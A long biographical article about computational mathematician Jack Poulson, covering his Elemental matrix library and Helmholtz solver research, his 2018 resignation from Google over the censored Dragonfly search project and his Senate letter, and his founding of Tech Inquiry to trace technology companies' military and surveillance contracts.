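# Jack Poulson: from computational mathematician to Google researcher to founder of Tech Inquiry

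## Doctoral work, the Elemental library and academic posts, to 2016

Jack Poulson is an American computational mathematician who moved from writing software for supercomputers to investigating what technology companies sell to governments. He received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2012 and then held posts at Stanford University and the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). He was a research scientist at Google from May 2016 to August 2018, and left over the company's plan for a censored Chinese search engine. In 2019 he co-founded Tech Inquiry, a small nonprofit that traces technology companies' military and surveillance contracts, which he directs.

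### Elemental

Many calculations in physics and engineering end in arithmetic on a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers that can get large. A square matrix with 100,000 rows has ten billion entries and fills 80 gigabytes at eight bytes an entry. Supercomputers that can handle such a matrix have distributed memory, which means each processor holds its own part of the data and must send messages to see the rest. The entries therefore have to be divided among the processors, and a bad division leaves most of the machine idle while a few processors finish.

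Two libraries from the mid-1990s, ScaLAPACK and PLAPACK, already handled matrix computations on distributed-memory machines, and both still had regular users when Poulson was a graduate student. Robert van de Geijn had contributed to ScaLAPACK's early design and led PLAPACK's. In *Elemental*, Poulson, Marker and van de Geijn (2010) asked what they would do differently if they could start again. Their answer was Elemental, an open-source C++ library for the same kind of computation.

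All three libraries treat the running processes (often one per processor core) as a grid with r rows and c columns, but they divide the matrix among them differently. ScaLAPACK cuts the matrix into square blocks and assigns them in turn, starting over when it reaches the edge of the grid. PLAPACK assigns blocks r times as wide as they are high, a shortcut that kept the code simple but reduced efficiency once the number of processes grew. Elemental assigns single entries, with entry (i, j) going to process (i mod r, j mod c), where "mod" gives the remainder after division.

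Take a 6×6 matrix on a grid of two rows and three columns, counting from zero. Entry (4, 5) goes to process (0, 2), because 4 leaves remainder 0 on division by 2, and 5 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. Now suppose the program is running an LU factorisation, which splits a matrix into a lower-triangular and an upper-triangular factor. It finishes with the top rows and left-hand columns first and keeps working on a shrinking corner at the bottom right. When only the last 3×3 corner remains, its nine entries belong to these processes:

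| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Row 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Row 5 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

All six processes still have something to do. Had the program dealt out 3×3 blocks instead, the whole corner would be one block on process (1, 1), and the other five would sit idle. (Two of them would never have had any data, since the matrix is only two blocks wide and the grid has three columns.)

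Real codes use much smaller blocks relative to the matrix, so the gap is smaller. Poulson, van de Geijn and Bennighof (2012), in *(Parallel) Algorithms for Two-sided Triangular Solves and Matrix Multiplication*, typically got the best results from ScaLAPACK's fastest routine with blocks of 32 rows, on matrices of up to 100,000 rows. The largest matrices therefore had about 3,000 blocks along each side, enough to keep every process busy until near the end.

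ScaLAPACK uses the same block size to distribute a matrix among processors and to compute with it. Smaller blocks spread the work more evenly, but processors do arithmetic fastest on chunks that just fit in their cache, the small fast memory next to the core. In 2010 the best chunk was usually 128 to 256 rows wide, so shrinking ScaLAPACK's blocks to a single entry would have slowed the arithmetic. Elemental uses separate sizes, which lets it distribute single entries and still compute in large chunks.

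An obvious objection is that single entries multiply the borders between processes, and with them the messages. The authors answered it with the Cholesky factorisation, a cheaper relative of LU for symmetric positive-definite matrices. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Factorise a small block on the diagonal. In ScaLAPACK one process does this while the others wait, and then it broadcasts the result. Elemental copies the block to every process and has them all do the same factorisation, which takes no longer than waiting.
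2. Update the strip to the right of that block. Each column of the strip is a separate problem, so Elemental gathers whole columns and deals them to all the processes. ScaLAPACK can use only the c processes in one row of the grid.
3. Subtract the strip's contribution from the remaining corner. Every process first collects the pieces of the strip that match its own rows and columns, and then updates its entries without further messages.

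ScaLAPACK has to send messages at the same points, so the extra overhead is small. *Elemental* (Poulson, Marker and colleagues, 2010), an enlarged version of the paper, puts the first step at about log₂(rc) short messages, compared with log₂(r) for ScaLAPACK. On a grid of 32 by 64 processes, that is 11 messages instead of 5.

All this depends on moving data efficiently from one layout to another, and distributing single entries helps here too. If the six processes of the 2×3 grid are numbered from 0 down its columns, the top row contains processes 0, 2 and 4. Suppose a list of numbers is distributed over all six, with entry i on process i mod 6, and the next operation needs every process in the top row to hold all the even-numbered entries. Processes 0, 2 and 4 already hold exactly those entries between them, because a number is even exactly when it leaves remainder 0, 2 or 4 on division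 by 6. They can therefore share their entries without sending any message outside the row. In general, on an r×c grid, the entries with i mod r = s are the union, over t from 0 to c − 1, of the entries with i mod rc = s + tr. Elemental handles this communication for the programmer. Each layout is a type of matrix, and setting a matrix of one type equal to a matrix of another sends the necessary messages.

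Poulson and his co-authors cared about that tidiness at least as much as about speed. ScaLAPACK's source is full of index arithmetic such as N-J-JB+JA, where one missing term causes a bug that is very hard to find. To show that their own code was easier to work with, they reported that one of them had taken a few weeks to move Elemental to an experimental 48-core Intel chip that lacked the usual message-passing software.

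The first speed tests ran on 240 cores of Ranger, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, with a combined peak of about 2.2 trillion operations a second and matrices of more than 50,000 rows. Elemental was faster than ScaLAPACK in matrix multiplication, triangular solves and both factorisations. ScaLAPACK's Cholesky speed rose and fell with the size of the matrix and improved near 53,760 rows, which is 15 × 16 × 224, a size at which blocks of 224 divide evenly over the 240 processes. That pattern is good evidence for the argument about uneven work. But Poulson and colleagues had barely tuned ScaLAPACK, and they called criticism of this "somewhat legitimate".

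For the enlarged paper, the team used 8,192 cores of a much bigger machine, an IBM Blue Gene/P at Argonne National Laboratory, with a peak of just over 27 trillion operations a second. They ran matrices of up to 100,000 × 100,000 and gave both libraries the same range of block sizes. One operation, a step in solving the generalised eigenvalue problems that Argonne's scientists cared about, ran 20 times faster in Elemental. Poulson and colleagues credited this to a smarter algorithm rather than to the library, and called every other difference insignificant by comparison. According to the follow-up study with Bennighof, ScaLAPACK also contained a second, far faster routine for the same operation, built on essentially the same algorithm as Elemental's. Elemental still beat that routine on 2,048 cores, but by a much smaller margin. Between the first draft and the journal version, *Elemental*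 (2013), the abstract's claim changed from "considerably better performance" to "competitive, if not superior".

The case for Elemental is mostly that it matched or beat the older libraries with much cleaner code. The library kept growing after the paper, and its documentation lists sparse solvers and many specialised factorisations. According to the documentation, the older libraries are easier to call from Fortran. Researchers still cite the journal paper, and the developers of SLATE, a newer linear algebra library, did so in 2025. Citations show that people know the design, but evidence that people run the code would be stronger.

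### The sweeping preconditioner

Poulson's 2012 dissertation, *Fast parallel solution of heterogeneous 3D time-harmonic wave equations*, put this machinery to work on waves. Its main subject is the Helmholtz equation, which describes a wave of a single frequency:

−Δu(x) − (ω² / c(x)²) u(x) = f(x)

Here f is the source (for example, a shot fired in a seismic survey), c(x) is the wave speed at each point x, and ω is the frequency. The unknown u(x) gives the strength and phase of the vibration at x. The Laplacian, Δ, measures how u at a point differs from its values nearby.

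The equation is harder to solve at high frequencies for two reasons, and their effects multiply. A computer solves it on a grid that needs around ten points per wavelength. Doubling the frequency halves the wavelength, so a three-dimensional grid needs eight times as many points, and the number of unknowns, N, grows like ω³. The equations also get harder to solve because the operator −Δ is positive but the frequency term is negative, and fast methods that rely on their sum being positive no longer work well. Iterative solvers, which improve a guess round by round, used to need about twice as many rounds at twice the frequency, for sixteen times the work overall. Direct solvers, which factorise the whole matrix once, need work proportional to N², or 64 times as much.

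A preconditioner is an approximate solution step that takes little computation and makes an iterative solver converge in fewer iterations. The mathematicians Björn Engquist and Lexing Ying had devised one that sweeps through the domain layer by layer. Poulson made it run on thousands of processors and described the work with them in *A Parallel Sweeping Preconditioner for Heterogeneous 3D Helmholtz Equations* (Poulson, Engquist and colleagues, 2012).

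The method starts from an exact procedure that takes too much computation to be practical. The procedure divides a cube of n × n × n grid points into n flat layers. Each layer interacts only with its two neighbours, so the procedure can eliminate the layers in order, carrying forward from each a matrix (a "Schur complement") that describes how the layers already eliminated respond to a disturbance on the current one. That matrix has n² rows and is full of nonzero numbers. Factorising it takes on the order of n⁶ operations, so doing this for all n layers takes on the order of n⁷, or N^(7/3) for N = n³ grid points.

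The preconditioner saves computation by using the physics of the waves. The carried matrix records how waves leave the current layer, travel back through the ground already swept, and return. If little returns, the distant layers hardly matter, so the preconditioner drops them and puts an absorbing boundary right behind the current layer. This boundary, called a "perfectly matched layer", is a few grid points thick, and waves die away in it without reflecting, as if the ground went on for ever. Each enormous problem becomes a thin, nearly two-dimensional slab that a sparse solver can factorise with little computation. One pass forward through the slabs and one pass back produce an approximate solution. GMRES, a standard iterative solver, then measures the remaining error and starts another pair of sweeps. The preconditioner also damps the waves slightly, replacing ω with ω + iα for α near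 2π, so that its errors do not build up over long distances.

The absorbing layer was γ grid points thick, with γ equal to 5 or 6 in the experiments. Handling about γ layers at a time leaves n/γ slabs, and factorising each takes O(γ³n³) work. The set-up therefore takes O(γ²n⁴) work, or O(γ²N^(4/3)) for N unknowns. Each later application takes O(γN log N) work, little more than proportional to N. This suits seismic surveys, which fire many shots into the same ground, because the set-up happens once and each shot needs only the faster applications.

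The preconditioner was hard to run in parallel. Different groups of processors can in principle factorise different slabs at the same time, but a sweep has to visit the slabs in order, so thousands of processors must work together on one thin slab after another. The usual way of solving with triangular factors scales poorly to that many processors. Poulson and colleagues used a known technique, inverting the dense triangular matrices in advance so that each solve became a multiplication. On 2,048 processes, this cut one application of the preconditioner from 6.13 seconds to 0.88 and added about 18 seconds to a set-up time of 175 seconds. Clique, the sparse solver that does this, is built on Elemental and uses its layouts.

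For a realistic test, they used the Overthrust model, an artificial block of ground 20 km square and 4.65 km deep with a geological fault running through it. At 3.175 Hz, the solver needed 63 rounds to reach five digits of accuracy. At 8 Hz, two and a half times the frequency, it needed 72 rounds, an increase of 14%. The 8 Hz run had about 120 million unknowns and took just under seven and a half minutes for four sources, including set-up.

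In his dissertation, Poulson reported larger runs that solved seismic problems with nearly a billion unknowns in a few minutes on several thousand processors. In *A Parallel Sweeping Preconditioner for High-Frequency Heterogeneous 3D Helmholtz Equations*, a talk at a workshop in Saudi Arabia, he reported solving the full Overthrust model at 30 Hz in fifteen minutes on 8,192 cores, to his knowledge the largest three-dimensional Helmholtz calculation yet. He used eight grid points per "characteristic" wavelength in the talk but roughly ten per shortest wavelength in the paper, so the 8 Hz and 30 Hz runs are not directly comparable.

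The number of rounds stays nearly flat in experiments, but this has not been proved. A known exception is ground with a large cavity, where waves bounce around and come back, so the assumption behind the absorbing boundary fails. The method also takes some tuning. In one test, on a channel that guides waves along its length, thickening the absorbing layer from five grid points to six cut the rounds from 52 to 27.

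In April 2013 the university's graduate school gave the work its Outstanding Dissertation Award. The Oden Institute's *CSEM Student Poulson wins UT Dissertation Award* (2013) lists possible uses, including finding oil, tracking underground contaminants and computing the radar cross-section of aircraft. It adds that developers were building his packages into PETSc, a widely used open-source library for solving partial differential equations.

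### Academic posts and the move out of academia

Poulson first went to Stanford, where he was a postdoctoral fellow in the mathematics department, working with Ying, according to Georgia Tech's *CSE Seminar* (2013), a notice for a talk he gave there on 25 January 2013. He was still a postdoc in April. According to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Jack Poulson*, he then became an assistant professor of computational science and engineering at Georgia Tech, and later returned to Stanford as an assistant professor of mathematics. He held both professorships between the spring of 2013 and May 2016.

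He has given two reasons for his discontent, one of which was the standing of software. In *Jack of All Computational Trades* (Holden, 2021), a profile by his old institute, he complained that his field lagged behind computer science in open publication and that universities treated writing open-source code as secondary to the mathematics. This was a practical problem for him because his main product was a software library. He told the institute he would never recommend his own path to a student.

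The other was a dispute over money. In an interview with Lucas Maaser, who was writing for a peace organisation, Poulson recalled taking a stand in academia over public funds that ended up in private intellectual property, a practice he thought was much more common in applied mathematics than in computer science. He did not name a university or project, but he added that resigning in protest is harder the second time, which suggests that the dispute had something to do with his leaving. He released his own software, Elemental and Clique, under open-source licences.

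Some of his academic research had military funding. Maaser reminded him of a podcast in which Poulson had worried about looking like a hypocrite because he had been a contractor for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Poulson did not dispute the description or say which programme he had worked on or when. The acknowledgements in the papers on Elemental and the Helmholtz equation list the National Science Foundation, Microsoft, Intel and a seismology consortium, among others, but not DARPA, so he probably held the contract after his doctorate.

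He continued to work in mathematics after he left for Google, and in 2020 the Royal Society published his *High-performance sampling of generic determinantal point processes*. A determinantal point process is a way of picking a random subset that favours variety. It starts from a matrix K with a row and a column for each item, and the chance that the subset includes a given group of items is the determinant of the corresponding part of K. If K is symmetric, the chance that it includes both items 1 and 2 is K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂². The more alike the items are, the larger K₁₂ is, and the less often they appear together. The subject is close to his earlier work, since software normally computes a large determinant by factorising the matrix.

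By 2021 he was spending nearly all his time on the nonprofit, but he still had views on his old field. He told Holden that the big technology companies had not designed their hardware and software for large physics problems, and so tended to replace detailed physical models with statistical ones. He said machine learning was "notoriously unstable and unreliable" on inputs unlike its training data. He wanted engineers to keep certifying predictions with rigorous mathematical models and to use machine learning alongside them. He offered no measurements, and he was talking about physical simulation rather than machine learning in general. This view fits his earlier work, in which his Helmholtz solver ran until the computed wave, substituted back into the equation, left a relative error below one part in 100,000.

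## Google research and the resignation over Dragonfly, 2016 to 2018

Poulson was a senior research scientist in Google's research and machine intelligence division. According to the Centre for Investigative Journalism, he worked on recommendation systems and natural language processing. The news site The Intercept described his speciality as "international query analysis", which meant making Google Search more accurate across many languages. He worked at the headquarters in Mountain View, California, until July 2017 and then in Toronto. He thought highly of his colleagues but had little say in what the company did. He told Holden that people who don't join a big company at a high level are unlikely to affect many decisions, especially about infrastructure.

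Dragonfly was a modified version of Google Search for China, so Poulson's work on how Search interpreted queries could have carried over into it. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project, and he was not one of them. Its engineers could therefore have used his work without telling him, though The Intercept presented this only as a possibility, and he never worked on Dragonfly directly.

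### Project Maven

Google's staff had already protested that year against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, begun in 2017, that uses AI to analyse drone video and other surveillance data. Google was a contractor, and more than 3,100 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In June 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract, according to KQED's *More than 1000 Google workers protest censored China search*. The dispute also led Google to publish AI principles, including a list of applications it would not pursue.

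Poulson took no part in the protests. He told Maaser that he had only recently taken a stand in the academic dispute over public funds, and wanted to make sure he still had a career. He had also worried that, as a former DARPA contractor, he would look like a hypocrite. He later praised the employees who had campaigned against Maven.

### From the leak to the Senate hearing

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then closed it, citing censorship and the hacking of Gmail accounts. In spring 2017 it started Dragonfly. According to The Intercept (2018), small teams built versions of an Android app, named "Maotai" and "Longfei", that filtered out content the Chinese Communist Party disliked.

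The Intercept exposed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018, and Poulson, like most of his colleagues, learned of it from the news. Many employees then searched Google's source code for the project. Google let its engineers read most of its code, and although it had hidden much of Dragonfly, some pieces remained visible. Employees shared links to what they found. Some profiles give the mistaken impression that Poulson discovered the project himself. For example, IOL's *Meet the former Google employee, who is connecting the dots*, a reprint from Fast Company, describes him encountering Dragonfly's source code while at Google.

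Poulson described the following weeks in an essay for The Intercept that December. A staff member who had secretly worked on Dragonfly wrote on the company's internal forum that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions". Poulson began asking his team and managers for an official response. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding an ombudsman and more openness about what they were building. Hundreds asked for answers at a company-wide meeting but got no substantive reply. Poulson, who was working remotely from Toronto, had no contact with the people organising inside the company, and he decided that leaving was the strongest statement he could make.

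On 20 August he circulated a six-page resignation letter on an internal network that most employees could read. He spent his notice period handing over projects and meeting increasingly senior managers. On 30 August he met Jeff Dean, the head of AI research and his link to Pichai, and came away disappointed. The next day, his last, he worked late and left his badge and laptop in an empty office. The parting advice in his exit interview was that Google could forgive his politics as long as he did nothing "unforgivable, like speaking to the press". (Holden's profile for the Oden Institute puts the resignation in 2019, the year in which Poulson told that story in a newspaper.)

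Poulson had not intended to speak to the press, but he changed his mind after reading an interview with John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company, Alphabet, who had remarked that some form of censorship exists almost everywhere. The Intercept published Poulson's account on 13 September and his full resignation letter six days later.

On 24 September he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to question Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, at a hearing on consumer privacy. He asked the senators to press Enright on the objections of 14 human rights organisations and on whether Google was keeping to its AI principles. He also asked them to protect future whistleblowers, because he expected Google to clamp down on the kind of internal investigation that had followed the leak.

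The hearing took place on 26 September, and *Senate Hearing 115-893* contains the transcript and Poulson's letter. Senator Ted Cruz had to ask several times before Enright confirmed that a Project Dragonfly existed. Enright said that Google was "not close to launching" a search product in China and that he was "not clear on the contours" of the project. When Cruz asked whether China censors its citizens, Enright said he was not sure he had an informed opinion. Cruz noted that more than twice as many Google employees had protested against working with the US military as against censoring search in China. Enright replied that he was glad employees could voice such concerns.

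### What he could verify

Poulson told the senators that he could "directly verify" four things about Dragonfly. Three were features of the software:

- a prototype interface that let a Chinese partner company look up a user's searches by phone number
- a blacklist that included the English term "human rights", the Mandarin terms for "student protest" and "Nobel prize", and a very large number of phrases about Xi Jinping and other Communist Party figures
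- code to ensure that searches returned only air-quality data approved by the Chinese government.

These match what employees had found in the source code, which he could read. They are good evidence of what Google had built, but a finished product might have differed. Two of them don't support the worst conclusions on their own. The interface gave a partner company access, so the Chinese state's access depended on what that company would hand over. The air-quality code restricted where the data came from, which doesn't prove that the data were false, though the authorities had a history of manipulating pollution figures.

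His fourth item was a "catastrophic failure" of Google's internal privacy review. He attributed the claim that people had "actively subverted" the review to one of the reviewers. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* correctly credited the reviewer in the body of the article, but its subheading attributed the claim to Poulson.

The same article gave a fuller account from unnamed sources. Dragonfly's engineers had told the privacy reviewers that the code did not involve user data, and the reviewers had approved parts of it. After the leak, the reviewers looked again and found that the system linked searches to phone numbers and tracked users' movements, IP addresses and clicks. They felt their colleagues had seriously and purposely misled them. Google's director of security and privacy denied later reports that the company had shut its privacy and security teams out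 of the project.

In a footnote, Poulson reminded the senators that Google had settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2011 after earlier privacy failures. The company had promised to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme for 20 years and undergo an independent review every two years.

### His argument and Google's replies

Poulson's main charge was that Google had broken its own AI principles, in which it promised not to "design or deploy" any technology "whose purpose contravenes" widely accepted norms of human rights and international law. Google kept saying that it was not close to launching anything, but the promise also covered design, which helped Poulson's case. Because the promise concerned a technology's purpose, Google could have argued that the project was meant to give Chinese users information and that censorship was a condition of doing so. That argument is harder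 to make for a tool for looking up people's searches by phone number.

He also objected to storing user data in mainland China, within reach of security agencies known for targeting activists and journalists. He wrote in his resignation letter that if Google accepted censorship and surveillance in return for access to the Chinese market, other governments would use that to push for compliance with their own security demands. Google never launched Dragonfly, so this prediction remains untested.

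His position was close to Google's own in 2010, when co-founder Sergey Brin, who had lived in the Soviet Union as a child, spoke against Chinese censorship. Poulson said this was the company he had joined. He was also offended that a joint letter from 14 human rights organisations had apparently not influenced the decision, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company's secretive China search project*.

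At their meeting, Dean argued that Google would censor only a small number of queries. Pichai made a similar argument in public that October, saying that "well over 99 percent" of queries would need no censorship. Poulson answered that human rights and basic political speech are "not an ignorable edge case". His argument was the stronger one. Most searches are about things like shopping and the weather, so a search engine could block every political query and still answer nearly all the others.

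Dean also compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants that US authorities obtain under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Other executives argued more broadly that governments make law-enforcement demands of Google all the time, and asked what harm could be demonstrated. Poulson replied in a New York Times opinion article, *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector* (2019), citing the case of Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist who had anonymously posted the Communist Party's instructions not to report on the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Yahoo, which also said it was complying with ordinary law enforcement, gave Chinese police his account details and IP address, and Shi received a ten-year prison sentence.

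The example answers the question about harm but doesn't fully answer Dean's point that the United States also conducts secret surveillance. A full answer would have required Poulson to explain how the two legal systems differ, which he did not do in the article.

Hennessy said that everyone who does business in China compromises some core values. He called it a legitimate question whether a censored Google would benefit Chinese users on balance, and said he did not know the answer. Poulson complained that such talk shifted the discussion from "concrete, indefensible details" to the vague language of difficult compromise. He wanted Pichai to respond to the admission that Google would be compromising its values.

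Poulson never really addressed whether Dragonfly would do more good than harm, and Google had a case that it would. Pichai said the prototype gave better information than existing Chinese search engines, for example about which medical treatments work. Someone who thinks mainly about consequences would have to weigh that benefit against the blacklist and the surveillance. Poulson argued from commitments Google had already made, and on that view better medical results could not make up for breaking them.

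### Resigning or staying

Some of Poulson's colleagues urged him to wait, because Google might still reverse its decision. He replied that he would have some chance of influencing that choice only if he resigned before Google made it. He believed he was one of about five employees to leave over Dragonfly, and was surprised there were not more.

He was harsher when he spoke to Maaser, saying that senior people he knew used talk of "change from the inside" as an excuse for inaction and did nothing that resembled organising. He called real organising more sustainable than individual protest because it builds power, and he pointed out that employees can pass information to the press anonymously. But unions represent workers, whose interests can differ from the public's, so he wanted unions to form coalitions with independent civil society groups.

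In his New York Times article, Poulson supported his colleagues' case more than he had in September 2018. He wrote that one rank-and-file engineer's complaints would not make a company act against its significant financial interests. He credited organised employees with ending Google's work on Maven. He also thought the only major setback to Dragonfly came when Google's privacy team stood up to management, which its members could do only because they still worked there.

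Unlike the privacy reviewers, Poulson was a researcher in another country with no formal role in the project, and his managers had given him no answers. He lost little influence by leaving and became free to speak under his own name, so resigning may have been right for him even if it would have been wrong for a privacy reviewer.

### The end of Dragonfly and of the human-rights clause

In December 2018, Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that work on Dragonfly was limited, and news reports that month described the project as effectively over. Employees saw signs of continuing work as late as March 2019. That July, Google's vice president for public policy, Karan Bhatia, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "we have terminated Project Dragonfly". Bhatia did not rule out censored products in the future and promised only to consult "key stakeholders" before any return to Chinese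 search.

It is hard to say how much Poulson's resignation contributed. By the time he went public, The Intercept had exposed the project, more than 1,400 employees had signed their letter and the human rights organisations had written theirs. Vice President Mike Pence demanded an end to Dragonfly that autumn. Others resigned too, and BuzzFeed News reported an internal list of seven employees who said they had quit over a lack of corporate transparency. In a case study for people considering blowing the whistle on AI companies, AIWI credits Poulson with drawing attention to the project but cautions that the outcomes were not solely his doing. At the hearing, Cruz based his questions about Dragonfly on news reports rather than on Poulson's letter. Poulson's clearest contribution was a signed, specific description of the software from a former employee, in the Senate's published record.

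Google removed the clause Poulson had relied on when it rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025. It dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The new version still mentions human rights. According to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and ways of gathering feedback, so that its work will "align with" human rights, international law, social responsibility and what users want.

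The new wording is a much weaker commitment. An employee could previously object, as Poulson did, that Google had promised not to build a particular project, but now the company can build it and say that it has taken care. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the revision in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025).

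In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for "any lawful purpose", including classified work, and a Google director resigned in protest, according to TechRadar. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, also resigned, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He had spent months doing what Poulson's colleagues had recommended in 2018. Before Google signed the deal, he drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight mechanisms and organised a petition to Jeff Dean that more than 250 colleagues signed.

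Employees also have fewer ways to organise than in August 2018. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that after Maven, Google shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists.

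## Tech Inquiry: its founding, funding and contract research

Poulson founded Tech Inquiry in summer 2019 with four other people from the technology industry. Laura Nolan had left Google over Project Maven, and Liz O'Sullivan had left Clarifai, a small AI company, over its work on drone surveillance. Both had major roles in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Irene Knapp, another former Google employee, was a privacy advocate, and Shauna Gordon-McKeon was a consultant who wrote open-source software to help groups govern themselves.

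The group began with advocacy. Poulson strongly believed that employees should have the right to know when they are working on something they may find unethical, according to RNZ's *Tech companies are evolving into military contractors* (2023). He had encountered the problem as an academic. In *The Tech Companies Building Weapons for War* (2020), he recalled that the US Department of Energy called all its work "stockpile stewardship" rather than weapons development, and that DARPA cleaned up its data-science problems to hide their purpose of making battle networks more lethal. For the first year or so, the founders mostly talked to journalists and deliberately avoided building software.

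That changed after Poulson wrote an opinion article about workers' right to organise. Defence officials invited him to meet them, and he attended confidential meetings with technology executives and senior military and intelligence officials, who treated him as the voice of engineers opposed to weapons work. He had been campaigning on human rights, but he told Maaser that the senior officials cared much more about keeping technology companies close to the military. He doubted that he had changed anyone's mind.

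He did learn how many official bodies existed to manage that relationship, and he began requesting their contracts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The replies were slow and heavily redacted. To write better requests, he had to understand the government's procurement records, which list what public bodies buy, from whom and for how much. He found these records worth studying in their own right.

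### Money and staff

Tech Inquiry takes no money from corporations or from foundations linked to technology billionaires, such as the Gates Foundation. In 2021 its most common source of income was individuals giving $50 a month, according to a profile on the website of the Action Center on Race and the Economy (ACRE), an advocacy group that has used Tech Inquiry's data. Everyone had worked unpaid until then, and the group had just raised enough for one part-time job, probably Poulson's. UNI Global, an international union federation, had also commissioned it to map the worldwide operations of cloud-computing companies, with funding from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation.

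Poulson told Maaser that most nonprofit funding in this field comes from the billionaires whom nonprofits ought to be criticising, and that even senior people leave for technology companies because nonprofits pay badly. He wanted the sector to live on small donations for now and eventually on taxes on the companies. His own rules limit what Tech Inquiry can do. He said that it lacks the resources for serious support of whistleblowers, whereas investigative research needs mainly labour.

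### How the research works

A typical investigation goes like this:

1. Copy the government's procurement and lobbying records into a database. The US federal system usually publishes 20,000 to 30,000 new contract summaries a day. Renting a server big enough for all of them would have cost $500 a month, so Poulson kept the full copy on his own workstation and put the most useful part online.
2. Search the descriptions for terms such as "facial recognition". He does this almost every day, and often hasn't heard of half the companies that come up.
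3. Match each contractor's name and identification number to a real company and its website.
4. Find its parent company, subsidiaries and investors.
5. Use a recommendation system to look for other companies with similar contracts.
6. File a FOIA request for any contract that looks interesting.

Matching company names takes a lot of work. The defence contractor SAIC split in two in 2013, and the new company took the name SAIC while the old one became Leidos. Poulson had to list more than 60 identification numbers to tell which company an entry for "SAIC" referred to. By July 2020 he had written over 9,000 rules for correcting company names and recorded more than 5,000 links between companies and their parents. The numbering system the government used belonged to a private company, Dun & Bradstreet, and was too inaccurate to rely on.

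The recommendation system draws on what Poulson built at Google, and the mathematics is again about large matrices. He described it in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020). It starts from a matrix A whose rows and columns stand for companies, agencies and words from contract descriptions. Each entry scores how strongly two of these occur together. The program looks for two much narrower matrices, X and Y, that make this quantity small:

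‖√W ∘ (A − XYᵀ)‖² + λ(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term measures how badly XYᵀ reproduces A, and the second keeps the numbers in X and Y from growing too large. W sets the weight of each error. Apart from a factor for each column, the weight is 1 for pairs that appear together in the records and 0.01 for pairs that don't, so the many blanks don't outweigh the few real links.

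X has 150 columns, so each company is represented by a list of 150 numbers. Two companies contract in similar ways if their lists, treated as arrows in 150-dimensional space, point in nearly the same direction. For Cellebrite Inc., which sells tools for extracting data from phones, the five nearest of more than 130,000 companies were its parent and four other forensics firms. The results for Microsoft were less intuitive and included several obscure federal contractors. Poulson used these results only to find companies worth looking up and drew no conclusions from them.

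### The 2020 study

Poulson's first big study responded to criticism that followed Google's withdrawal from Maven. Executives and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had variously called a technology company's refusal to build weapons "treasonous" and part of a divide that threatened national security. Defense One (2018) called the rift "real, deep, and a long time coming". Poulson ranked about 20 companies and other contractors by their business with 26 military, law-enforcement and diplomatic bodies from the start of 2016 to July 2020.

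He ranked the companies because the dollar figures are hard to interpret. When the Pentagon awarded Microsoft the JEDI cloud-computing contract in October 2019, the first entry in the records showed $0 committed and a ceiling of $10 billion, and the Pentagon had guaranteed the winner only $1 million. Each contract has three values (the amount legally committed, the amount including options already taken up, and the ceiling), so Poulson ranked every company by all three and kept its best rank. For example, IBM came 2nd, 3rd and 19th at Customs and Border Protection, and he recorded it as 2nd.

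Many technology companies sell through resellers, so a search by contractor misses those sales. Poulson searched contract descriptions for product names, read through the results by hand and estimated how much of each payment reached the company. He kept 6,860 contracts for Microsoft, 477 for Amazon and 384 for Google. These were contracts between the government and resellers, though he called them subcontracts. A few only mentioned the company in passing, and he counted those as worth nothing.

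The Hewlett Packard group of companies ranked highest, with a top-ten place at 8 of the 26 bodies. IBM, Microsoft and Dell also ranked high. Amazon sold almost entirely through resellers. Palantir and Anduril, the start-ups best known for military work, were comparatively minor contractors. Breaking Defense (2020) concluded that the Pentagon talked about buying from small, agile firms but bought mostly from very large ones. Of the well-known companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be avoiding major military and police contracts.

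*Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?*, a post on the procurement blog Acquisition Talk, made the fair complaint that Poulson had not reported each company's government income as a share of its revenue. In a quick search, the blogger found that Microsoft received between $100 million and $500 million a year from the government, less than half of one per cent of its 2019 revenue. The blogger saw the divide as economic, because such small sums don't justify the trouble of winning government work.

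The blogger also found $16 million for Amazon in the 2020 financial year, but warned that this might be too low. It probably was, since Poulson later traced more than $100 million in Amazon cloud sales through two resellers to two immigration agencies, though over several years. The ranking method is also biased, because keeping the best of three results makes every company's position look better than it is. Before Poulson added reseller contracts, Microsoft's second place at the Defense Information Systems Agency came entirely from the maximum value of the JEDI contract.

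The study is good evidence that Silicon Valley had not abandoned the Pentagon. It can't settle whether engineers and soldiers understood each other, which was part of Defense One's argument. (A senior executive had told its contributors that none of the company's engineers had ever seen anyone from the military.)

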